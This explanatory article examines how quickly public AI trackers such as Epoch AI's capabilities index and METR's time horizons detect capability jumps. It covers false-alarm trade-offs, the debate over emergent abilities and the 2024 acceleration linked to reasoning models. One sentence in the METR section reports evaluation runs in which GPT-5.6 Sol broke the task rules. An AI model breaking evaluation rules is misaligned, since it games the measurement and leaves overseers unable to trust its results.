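# How reliably public AI trackers detect capability jumps as they happen

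## What public trackers record and what counts as a capability jump

A public AI tracker, sometimes called an observatory, is a regularly updated source on how well AI systems score on tests, how much computing power their developers have, or what harm the systems have done. Research groups, a government institute, companies, universities and volunteers run these trackers. Policymakers, journalists and researchers use them to judge how fast AI is changing. Most attention goes to frontier models, those at or near the highest measured capability at a given date.

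Some of the people who run trackers hope to give early warning. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, argues that the world needs "evidence-backed early warnings" because events could move too fast for people to respond once a danger is obvious. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) proposes its combined test score as a possible alarm for a sudden speed-up in AI progress. A tracker with accurate numbers can still fail to give early warning if it publishes them too late or covers the wrong models.

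### Capability, compute and incidents

Capability trackers collect results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model estimated from results on many benchmarks. The version Ho and colleagues described in December 2025 covered about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. METR runs its own tests on more than a hundred software tasks and reports a "time horizon" for each model, the length of task, measured in human expert working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

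The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation in the British government's science and technology department, has tested over 30 models since November 2023. It shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies until it released its first public trends report in December 2025. Artificial Analysis, a San Francisco company, has benchmarked more than 500 models and combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index. Stanford University's AI Index comes out once a year, so it is more useful for checking capability jumps afterwards than for noticing them as they happen.

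Nearly all of these groups depend on AI companies in some way. Epoch AI's largest donor is the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, which gave it $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders* page. The same page lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and discloses that Epoch AI holds some semiconductor and AI stocks. Google DeepMind researchers also funded and took part in the work on the combined score. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it relies on the companies for model access and free usage. Private investors back Artificial Analysis, and the AI Index has people from Anthropic and Google on its steering committee. These ties give developers some influence over which models outsiders can test and how early, though they don't show that any score is biased.

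Compute trackers record the inputs to AI, and Epoch AI is again the main source. Its model database covers over 3,500 systems and includes estimates of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its other datasets cover more than 500 computing clusters, over 170 types of AI chip, who owns the chips and how much computing power the leading developers use. Coefficient Giving funded a separate data center tracker with a $2.7 million grant in March 2026. These figures help indicate what a developer could build, but they don't measure what a finished model can do.

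Incident trackers start with events in the world. The AI Incident Database is a project of the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a report, and a small group of editors decides what to include. Its early entries include a fatal self-driving car crash and a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error. The Digital Safety Research Institute provides much of the support, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $100,000 grant. Even so, McGregor (2026) reported rising hosting costs in *Funding the AIID* and appealed for sponsors for the collection, which had over 5,000 reports.

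The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a more automated monitor. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort news stories into incidents, where an AI system led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could have. The software runs daily on events from one to four days earlier. Both collections depend on press coverage or published research, so a new capability appears in them only after someone has used it, something has gone wrong and someone has written about it.

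### Level jumps and accelerations

A capability jump is a change in AI capability larger than the earlier trend predicted. It can be a level jump or an acceleration. In a level jump, a single model scores well above the trend line, whatever happens to the trend afterwards. In an acceleration, the rate of improvement rises and stays higher, and the date at which the fitted line changes slope is called the breakpoint.

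To illustrate the difference, suppose the best model's score on a hypothetical index has been rising by 2 points a quarter, and something changes after quarter 4.

| Quarter | Old trend continues | Level jump | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| 5 | 108 | 114 | 110 |
| 6 | 110 | 116 | 114 |
| 7 | 112 | 118 | 118 |
| 8 | 114 | 120 | 122 |

The level jump puts the score 6 points above the old trend in quarter 5, and the gap stays that size. The acceleration starts with a gap of only 2 points, small enough to be mistaken for measurement error, and widens by 2 points each quarter. The two series have the same score in quarter 7, so someone looking only at that quarter's leading model could not tell which change had happened, even though the two lead to very different expectations for the following year.

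Writers often use "accelerating" more loosely than this. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* lists as its first finding that AI capability is accelerating, and cites a coding benchmark on which performance rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in a year. That is a large gain, but showing acceleration would also require the rate of gain in earlier years and a scale on which equal steps mean equal progress, and the summary gives neither.

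### The dates in a model's life

Whether a tracker detects a capability jump as it happens depends on which event counts as the start. Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March and its engineers begin using it in their own work on 10 March. An outside institute starts testing it on 20 May, the developer releases it on 1 June, and a tracker publishes the first independent score on 15 June. The reporting lag (the time between an event and its appearance in a public tracker) is 14 days if counted from release and 106 days if counted from the end of training. The developer's staff had been using the model for 97 of those 106 days.

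In this example, the developer could have known about a jump in March, the institute in late May and the public in mid-June. The first outside test may come before or after release. METR sometimes tests models that are not yet public, but its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR publishes a result only once the model is public and it is confident in the estimate. An evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

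The date to count from depends on the purpose of the warning. A company that fears attacks by criminals using a new model mostly cares about the release date. Someone worried that AI is speeding up AI research inside the laboratories should count from the start of internal use, and by that standard a score published on release day can already be months late. The end of training is the hardest date to determine because developers keep training the model after the main run, a stage called post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites several studies in which post-training brought out latent abilities and made models with similar training compute perform very differently.

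### Misses, false alarms and delays

A detector can fail by never reporting a real jump (a miss), reporting a jump that did not occur (a false alarm), or reporting a real jump late (a delay). Reducing one of these failures usually makes another worse. To see why in the invented index, suppose each quarterly score scatters around its true value with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the tracker's staff announce a jump whenever a score exceeds the old trend by a fixed number of points, which they have to choose.

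| Distance above the old trend that triggers an alarm | Chance of at least one false alarm in eight quarters without any change | Quarter in which the accelerating series reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 75% | 5 |
| 4 points | 17% | 6 |
| 6 points | 1% | 7 |

With the strictest rule the staff almost never raise a false alarm, but they typically learn of the acceleration half a year later than with the loosest. They also miss more. A single model that really stands 3 points above the trend would trigger the loosest rule about 69% of the time and the strictest about 7%. (The calculation assumes that the staff know the old trend exactly and that errors are independent and normally distributed. Real trackers have neither luxury.)

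Better data would allow earlier detection without more false alarms. If more tests per model cut the scatter in half, a threshold of 3 points would give the same 1% false alarm rate that a threshold of 6 points gave before, and the accelerating series would cross it in quarter 6. So any claim that a tracker "detected" something should state the date and the standard of proof. Ho and colleagues report that, in simulated data, their method reliably finds a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months.

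### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

All of this assumes that a sudden rise in scores reflects a sudden rise in capability. Researchers have argued about that since 2022, when *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Typically, scores on a task stay near chance as models grow, then climb steeply past some threshold. On a test of short arithmetic problems, models in the GPT-3 family scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. On another test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two contexts, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, but Google's much larger PaLM later succeeded without the design changes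 they had suggested.

If that picture is right, it is bad news for trackers, since no trend line through the smaller models would have given any warning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that the suddenness mostly comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, and the scoring rule gives credit only if all *L* steps are right. If the steps are independent, the model's expected score is *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *pᴸ*. Here is what happens on a ten-step task when *p* improves by the same amount with every generation of models:

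| Generation | Each step right | Average wrong steps out of 10 | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 1 | 34.9% |

The middle columns change at a constant rate. The last column barely moves for three generations, then gains 24 points between the fourth and the fifth. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. With 100 questions, the first generation has a 91% chance of scoring zero and the second about 55%, so a chart may well show both at zero despite steady progress.

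Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models' answers to multiplication and addition problems. When they rescored the same answers by how many characters or word pieces were wrong, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they added more test questions, even the small models scored above chance under the original all-or-nothing rule. They also reviewed the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found that more than 92% appeared under two scoring rules: exact match with the right answer, and multiple choice with no credit for a near miss.

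Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can disguise gradual improvement as emergence. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that a finer measure was improving while the headline score stayed flat. They thought scoring was only part of the explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where partial credit is not the issue, and because the finer measure did not let them predict when the headline score would rise sharply. The first objection has weakened. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth, and the jumps in Google's LaMDA models disappeared. The second objection still stands and may matter more for a tracker.

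Later work found that some jumps remain even under finer scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues used two large multiple-choice exams to test models during training. They plotted results against pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. This held for accuracy, the Brier score and another continuous measure. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that jumps vanished under finer scores, but they used different models, tests and horizontal axes, so both results can be correct. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

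It is also somewhat unclear what a smooth curve would prove. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks sudden under a yes-or-no score but gradual under a finer one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the answer depends on what the score means for mastery of the task, and the ten-step example supports this. The underlying skill improves steadily in that example, but an employer who needs the whole job done sees a real jump, from a usable result about once in 35 attempts with the third generation to about once in three with the fifth.

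This problem affects trackers because all-or-nothing rules remain common. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists several in its current index. In one coding test, failing any blocking check reduces the score for a task to zero, and in a test on long documents, an answer has to satisfy every criterion. A steep rise on such a test is weak evidence of an acceleration until someone has checked a finer score or tests of different difficulty. Combined indices include a version of the comparison across tests. Ho and colleagues estimate how steeply each benchmark's scores rise with capability, so that a burst of progress on one steep test need not register as a burst in general capability.

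## How a combined benchmark index detects an acceleration

To detect an acceleration with a combined index, researchers first put models that took different tests on a single scale, then check whether scores on that scale have begun to rise faster. Ho and colleagues developed both steps in the paper behind the ECI, tested them on simulated data and then applied them to real models.

### Putting different tests on one scale

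The scale comes from one formula:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

*C* is a model's capability and *D* is a benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast scores on it rise as models improve. σ (sigma) is an S-shaped curve, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

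For example, the paper puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5, which came out almost two and a half years later, at 2.65. WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The other two benchmarks in this table are invented.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | Predicted score, GPT-4 | Predicted score, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0 | 1 | 83% | 93% |
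| Invented, medium | 2 | 4 | 17% | 93% |
| Invented, hard | 4 | 4 | under 0.1% | 0.4% |

Only the medium benchmark separates the two models clearly, because both do well on WinoGrande and both fail the hard test. With many benchmarks of different difficulty, it's possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both of their tests.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own runs under a consistent setup, and others came from outside sources, where the scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and runs it through a task) often differed between models. A computer fits the formula in seconds by adjusting the capabilities, difficulties and slopes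 to make the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a mild penalty on extreme values. There are 253 numbers to estimate, and only about five scores for each.

The units are arbitrary, because adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. The paper therefore fixes WinoGrande's values and measures everything else relative to them. The public ECI uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

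The fit doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't force capability to rise over time. The formula assumes that one number can describe a model, which is only roughly true. For example, several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images. A jump in a single skill would therefore show up only partly as a higher overall score, and partly as a poor fit.

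The scale's difficulty estimates are least reliable for the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Ho and colleagues suspect that their own estimates for these benchmarks are too high. This matters for detecting a jump because the newest benchmarks also have the most room left for scores to rise.

### Looking for a bend in the trend

For the second step, Ho and colleagues plot frontier models' capabilities against release dates and fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. A computer picks the breakpoint that gives the best fit. They then divide the slope after the breakpoint by the slope before it and count a ratio above a chosen threshold as an acceleration.

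A simulation with a known acceleration tested how quickly the method detects one. Simulated capability rose at about the real frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year, then sped up, while benchmarks kept getting harder at the old rate. Each simulated model was scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the detection method used only those scores.

Detecting a doubling takes two to three months if noise is moderate and all models speed up. Noise had the largest effect, with detection taking 4.1 times as long on average when noise rose from half the baseline to four times the baseline. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

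Ho and colleagues also ran the method on artificial data with no acceleration. It raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. They therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, alongside other evidence, and describe the detection method as fairly ad hoc. In their shorter web summary, they repeat the two-to-three-month figure and mention early warning, but leave out the false alarms.

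### How much an alarm should change someone's mind

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace of AI progress has recently doubled, and then the method raises an alarm. Assume the method catches 90% of real doublings, since the paper reports how long detection takes but not how often it succeeds. In 1,000 cases with that 10% chance, 100 would involve a real doubling and produce 90 alarms. The other 900 would produce 342 false alarms at the average false-alarm rate of 38%. Of the 432 alarms, 90 would be real, so the official should now put the chance of a doubling at about 21%.

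| False-alarm rate | Chance of a doubling after an alarm | Chance of a doubling if there is no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 42% | 1.3% |
| 38% | 21% | 1.8% |
| 54% | 16% | 2.4% |

At the average rate, an alarm roughly doubles the official's estimate, while the absence of one cuts it to about a fifth. On these assumptions, the method is more useful for ruling out a doubling than for confirming one. The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who thought a doubling was 50% likely would raise that to 70% after an alarm.

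A second index could help a lot if its errors were independent of the first's. If it had the same error rates and also raised an alarm, the official's estimate would rise from 21% to 38%.

### Three months of acceleration in real scores

The extra progress from the simulated doubling can be smaller than the uncertainty in a real ECI score. If frontier progress rose from 15 points a year to 30, the extra gain after three months would be 3.75 points. In Epoch AI's data from December 2025, the uncertainty interval for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then the top model, ran from 151.5 to 158.4, a span of about 7 points, or nearly twice the extra gain.

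By September 2026, when the same model was ten months old, more test results had narrowed Epoch AI's interval for it to between 151.3 and 155.1. That interval was still as wide as the three-month gain.

A trend line also averages out some of the error across models, but it has few models to average. In the same data, 13 reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) each set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026. That is about one every 53 days, so a three-month period would usually include one or two. Their errors are also not fully independent, because the models are scored on many of the same benchmarks.

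Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis gives a range in which the next record-setting model should fall 90% of the time if the trend continues. For mid-August 2026, the trend line was at 164.5 and the top of the range was 169.9. To stand out, a new model would have had to beat the trend by more than 5 points, or four to five months of progress at the current pace. If the pace had doubled then, frontier scores would have taken five or six months to rise above the range. A test that combined several models might detect the change faster, but it would raise more false alarms.

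### The acceleration of 2024

The best real case so far began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The full o1 followed on 17 December.

When Ho and colleagues ran their method on real scores, the best breakpoint was in April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units per year before that date and 0.689 per year after it, a ratio of 1.95. Their threshold for an acceleration was 2, so this narrowly failed to count as one. When they added sparser data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7.

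A test with a threshold of 2 will miss about half of true doublings if the errors fall evenly on both sides, because the estimated ratio will come out below 2 about half the time. With a detection rate of 50% instead of the 90% assumed above, an alarm would raise the official's estimate from 10% to only 13%.

In a separate analysis of 149 models up to December 2025, Epoch AI reached a similar result. Only 17 of those models had set a record. The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 ECI points a year. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes was wide, from 1.3 to 3.1. The data favored a bend over a single straight line by a factor of 5.7, so someone who had thought a bend 10% likely would now think it about 39% likely. The evidence for a bend is decent but well short of certain, even though the data extend more than a year past the breakpoint.

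Epoch AI's 90% interval for the breakpoint runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, which is oddly early because it ends before anyone could use a reasoning model. Progress may have sped up earlier for other reasons, but a simpler explanation is that the method requires its two lines to meet, which could make the estimated breakpoint too early.

Epoch AI's later analysis fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models and lets them start at different heights. The non-reasoning line rises by about 6 points a year and the reasoning line by 14. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is 4.7 points higher, which is nearly nine months of progress at the non-reasoning pace. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model came out. A method that can only fit joined lines would therefore show an autumn jump followed by faster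 progress as a bend in the spring, so April 2024 is probably not the date of any real event.

#### Who could have known, and when

Nobody could have run this test in the spring or summer of 2024. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, only five models set a record between March 2023 and the end of August 2024, which is too few for fitting two joined lines, since that requires estimating four numbers. Many of the benchmarks did not exist yet either. Ho and colleagues list 39 in their appendix, and 22 of them came out on or after 11 April 2024.

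A single model's score might have revealed the change sooner. With today's scores, o1-preview and o1-mini both fall near the top of the range that Epoch AI gives for the next non-reasoning model. The full o1 scores 142.7, more than 3 points above the range. The earliest date on which one score would have clearly broken the old trend is therefore 17 December 2024, and even that is optimistic, because both the range and the scores depend on results that came later.

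METR published the first hint of an acceleration in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested 13 frontier models on 170 tasks. They found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but added that the trend "may have accelerated in 2024". Ho and colleagues interpreted these results as a possible drop in the doubling time from seven months to four, or 1.75 times the earlier pace. Epoch AI later estimated a smaller speed-up of 40%, starting in October 2024.

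Epoch AI launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in October 2025, according to its *Epoch Impact Report 2025*. The launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, suggested that the index might reveal changes in the pace of progress. Epoch AI soon reported such a change, which had occurred about a year before the launch.

| Date | Event | Time since the first reasoning models |
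|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview and o1-mini | |
| December 2024 | OpenAI releases o1, which stands clearly above the old trend in later data | 3 months |
| March 2025 | Kwa and colleagues report a possible acceleration | 6 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI launches the ECI | 13 months |
| December 2025 | Ho and colleagues report a slope ratio of 1.95 | 15 months |
| April 2026 | Epoch AI reports strong evidence of acceleration on three measures | 19 months |

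Much of this delay arose because there was no ready-made index and nobody was running the test. It is hard to say how much time such an index would have saved without a proper backtest, which would rebuild the index for each month using only the benchmarks and scores available then. Ho and colleagues used a simpler method. They extended the frontier trend from the start of September 2024 and found that it would have slightly underestimated the following year's models. They chose that date because it was the worst possible time to make a forecast, right before reasoning models arrived. Their result shows that the old trend stopped holding, but not when an analyst would have had enough evidence to say so.

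### Testing eight curves instead of one bend

A bend is only one way for progress to speed up. It could also rise along a smooth curve without any breakpoint, a possibility that Epoch AI's earlier analysis had left for future work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, compared eight shapes:

- a single straight line
- separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models
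- a line with at most one breakpoint
- five curves that steepen gradually, including an exponential and a hyperbola that would reach infinity on a finite date

The researchers tried these shapes on four measures of capability. The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. They built the third from answers to individual questions on several math benchmarks, and the fourth from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

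A more flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better, so the researchers judged each curve shape by its predictions. They fitted it to the early part of a series, predicted the later scores, then added one more data point and repeated the process. They mainly compared the errors in predictions up to six months ahead. They also selected the data in four ways, for instance by counting only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and reached the same broad conclusions.

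Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. They showed a one-off jump in level in 2024 and an acceleration to about two to three times the earlier rate of progress. Several of the other steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the precise growth rate remains uncertain. The choice of curve matters for forecasts, but a new straight line and a curve that keeps steepening can look much alike for a year or two.

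On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. The data also included only about a year from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed.

The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, so the fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where correctness is harder to check.

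This study comes closer to a backtest than the earlier ones because it hides later models from each fit, but it still uses hindsight in two ways. Its ECI scores come from the 2026 version of the index, which includes information from later benchmarks about older models. The winning shape also depends on knowing which models count as reasoning models, and there were none in June 2024, when the data for the first ECI fit ends.

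### A flaw that both measures might share

The ECI and METR's time horizon both point to an acceleration in 2024, but their agreement may be weaker evidence than it appears because both could share the same error. Each measure links older, easier tasks to newer, harder ones, and an error in linking them can make steady progress look like an acceleration.

METR combines two sets of tasks. Kwa and colleagues used 66 short tasks that take a skilled person between 1 and 30 seconds, while most of the others take between a minute and about 30 hours. Success on a long task, like any all-or-nothing score, can rise sharply when a model improves only a little at each step. If a single curve covers both sets, a model's time horizon may start to climb faster only because models have moved from the short tasks to the long ones.

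The ECI's join is more gradual. More than half of its benchmarks appeared from April 2024 onwards, and many of them test math, coding or multi-step tasks, which are strengths of reasoning models. As these tests became a larger share of the index, its measure of general capability may have shifted towards what the new models did well. Giving each benchmark its own slope helps only if all of them follow the same basic S-shape.

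Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the scores about equally well. So the scores don't determine which scale has evenly spaced units, which a claim about acceleration needs. The paper reports a high correlation between ECI-style scores and the logarithm of time horizons (an *R*² of 0.85), but this doesn't show that the units are evenly spaced, because two measures with the same distortion would also agree. In the earlier example, a second alarm raised the official's estimate from 21% to 38%. If the same flaw caused both alarms, the estimate should stay close to 21%.

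Some published checks weaken the objection but don't answer it. Kwa and colleagues left out the short tasks and found that the time horizon's growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period since 2019, so the join did not have a large effect on the overall rate up to then. Ho and colleagues refitted their model 100 times, leaving out a random set of benchmarks each time, and the pace of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the runs, but this tested the average pace and not the bend. Ho and colleagues also compared recent benchmarks that leading developers report in their own announcements with recent benchmarks that they don't report. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on the first group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

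The best evidence that harder tests alone did not cause the apparent acceleration is that reasoning models scored higher than non-reasoning models released around the same time. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, in January 2025. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7. That 6.6-point gap comes from training done after the base model was finished, and it equals about a year of progress on the old trend. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a large non-reasoning model released in late February 2025, scores 137.6, 5 points below o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier.

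Stretching the scale could change the size of these gaps but not the order of the models, so the jump itself is hard to dismiss, at least on the kinds of tasks in the index. The claim that the pace of progress roughly doubled is weaker, because it depends on the spacing of the scale and on how heavily the index weighs math and coding. WeirdML V2, the only one of Epoch AI's four measures that comes from a single set of tests, is also the only one that shows no acceleration. A flaw shared by the other three measures would produce that pattern, but so would WeirdML V2's five-attempt limit and its short record before reasoning models.

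## What happens when models outgrow the tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too high for it to separate them. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of general knowledge, frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so these models have almost nothing left to gain. METR's time horizon fails differently because it has no maximum score. Its estimates keep rising, but the uncertainty around them grows until they give little information about how strong the newest models are, as happened during 2026.

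### How METR calculates a time horizon

The basic method has stayed the same since Kwa and colleagues introduced it in March 2025. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt each task, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours. When METR has no reliable human time for a task, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

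METR then runs each AI model on each task several times, typically six or eight, and marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with this formula:

chance of success = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here, *t* is how long the task takes a human, β (beta) sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. A computer finds the values of *h* and β that best fit the model's passes and failures.

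The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

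METR estimates the uncertainty by recalculating the horizon many times with randomly redrawn sets of tasks and attempts. If a few tasks strongly affect the result, the uncertainty interval is wide.

### Why the upper bound disappears

METR can locate the 50% point well only if the model fails some of the tasks. Suppose the ten longest tasks in a suite each take people 16 hours, and each doubling of a model's horizon multiplies its odds of solving one of them by 2.7. The table gives the chance of three results for models with different true horizons.

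| True horizon | Chance of solving one 16-hour task | Solves 5 of 10 | Solves 9 of 10 | Solves all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 27% | 7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 25% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 32 hours | 73% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| 64 hours | 88% | 0.3% | 38% | 28% |
| 128 hours | 95% | under 0.1% | 31% | 62% |
| 256 hours | 98% | under 0.1% | 15% | 83% |

A model that solves five of the ten tasks probably has a horizon between 8 and 32 hours. If it solves nine, anything from 32 to 256 hours is plausible. If it solves all ten, a longer horizon always fits the result better, so the test gives a rough minimum but no maximum.

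### The chart from January to June 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released on 29 January, expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. The extra tasks narrowed the intervals around METR's estimates. For Claude Opus 4.5, then the leading model, the upper bound fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

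The revision also changed the apparent pace of progress:

| Period | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

When METR retested existing models on different tasks, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Because the models were the same, the changes were not themselves a sign of acceleration. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* cited the revision as confirmation that growth had been faster since 2024, with a caveat about the choice of tasks. A reader in January could still reasonably conclude that horizons had been doubling every three to five months.

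METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated. On 20 February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR's first estimate for the model was about 14.5 hours, which it corrected in March to 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Opus 4.5's horizon had been about 5 hours. At the January doubling times, a model released two and a half months later should have reached 7.5 to 9 hours. Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours is well above that, but its interval contains the whole expected range. So the chart was good evidence that Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessor, but not that it had broken the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, still found the result informative. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon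 would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March that forecast seemed much too conservative, even without taking the 12-hour figure literally.

The March correction removed a penalty term that had mistakenly been included in the curve fitting. The term had made every curve slightly too shallow, which tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. METR found that removing it reduced recent estimates by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less, so the old chart had slightly exaggerated growth. In the same analysis, METR examined how other reasonable choices would affect the estimate for Opus 4.6.

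| Choice | Opus 4.6's time horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected estimate | 12 hours |
| Treat every attempt on tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in task lengths | about 8 hours, very uncertain |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours |

Oddly, giving the model credit for more short tasks lowers its horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that should be very easy, and the formula can fit those failures only by making the curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. The drop when public tasks are excluded comes mostly from a few machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

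On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite had few tasks that long and none over 30 hours. By then, three months after the release of Opus 4.6, the January doubling times implied a horizon of 19 to 24 hours, so the new model could have been below the trend, on it or far above it. In June, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored runs in which the model broke the rules. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

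### METR's replies to its critics

Critics objected that the intervals were too wide to separate models that clearly differed in ability, and asked why METR had not added more long tasks. METR's staff accepted much of this criticism. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein wrote in a comment Lee quotes. His colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the first Opus 4.6 estimate to about 8 hours or to about 20.

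Staff also defended the comparisons between models. Most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite, and all the models face largely the same tasks. An unusually easy set would raise all their time horizons together, so one model can be clearly better than another even when their intervals overlap. Staff said they were working on adding long tasks, but that money was not the only obstacle. Measuring how long people take to complete the tasks had already required several researcher-years, and the data were still incomplete. Models had also partly saturated one newer suite while METR and Epoch AI were still building it.

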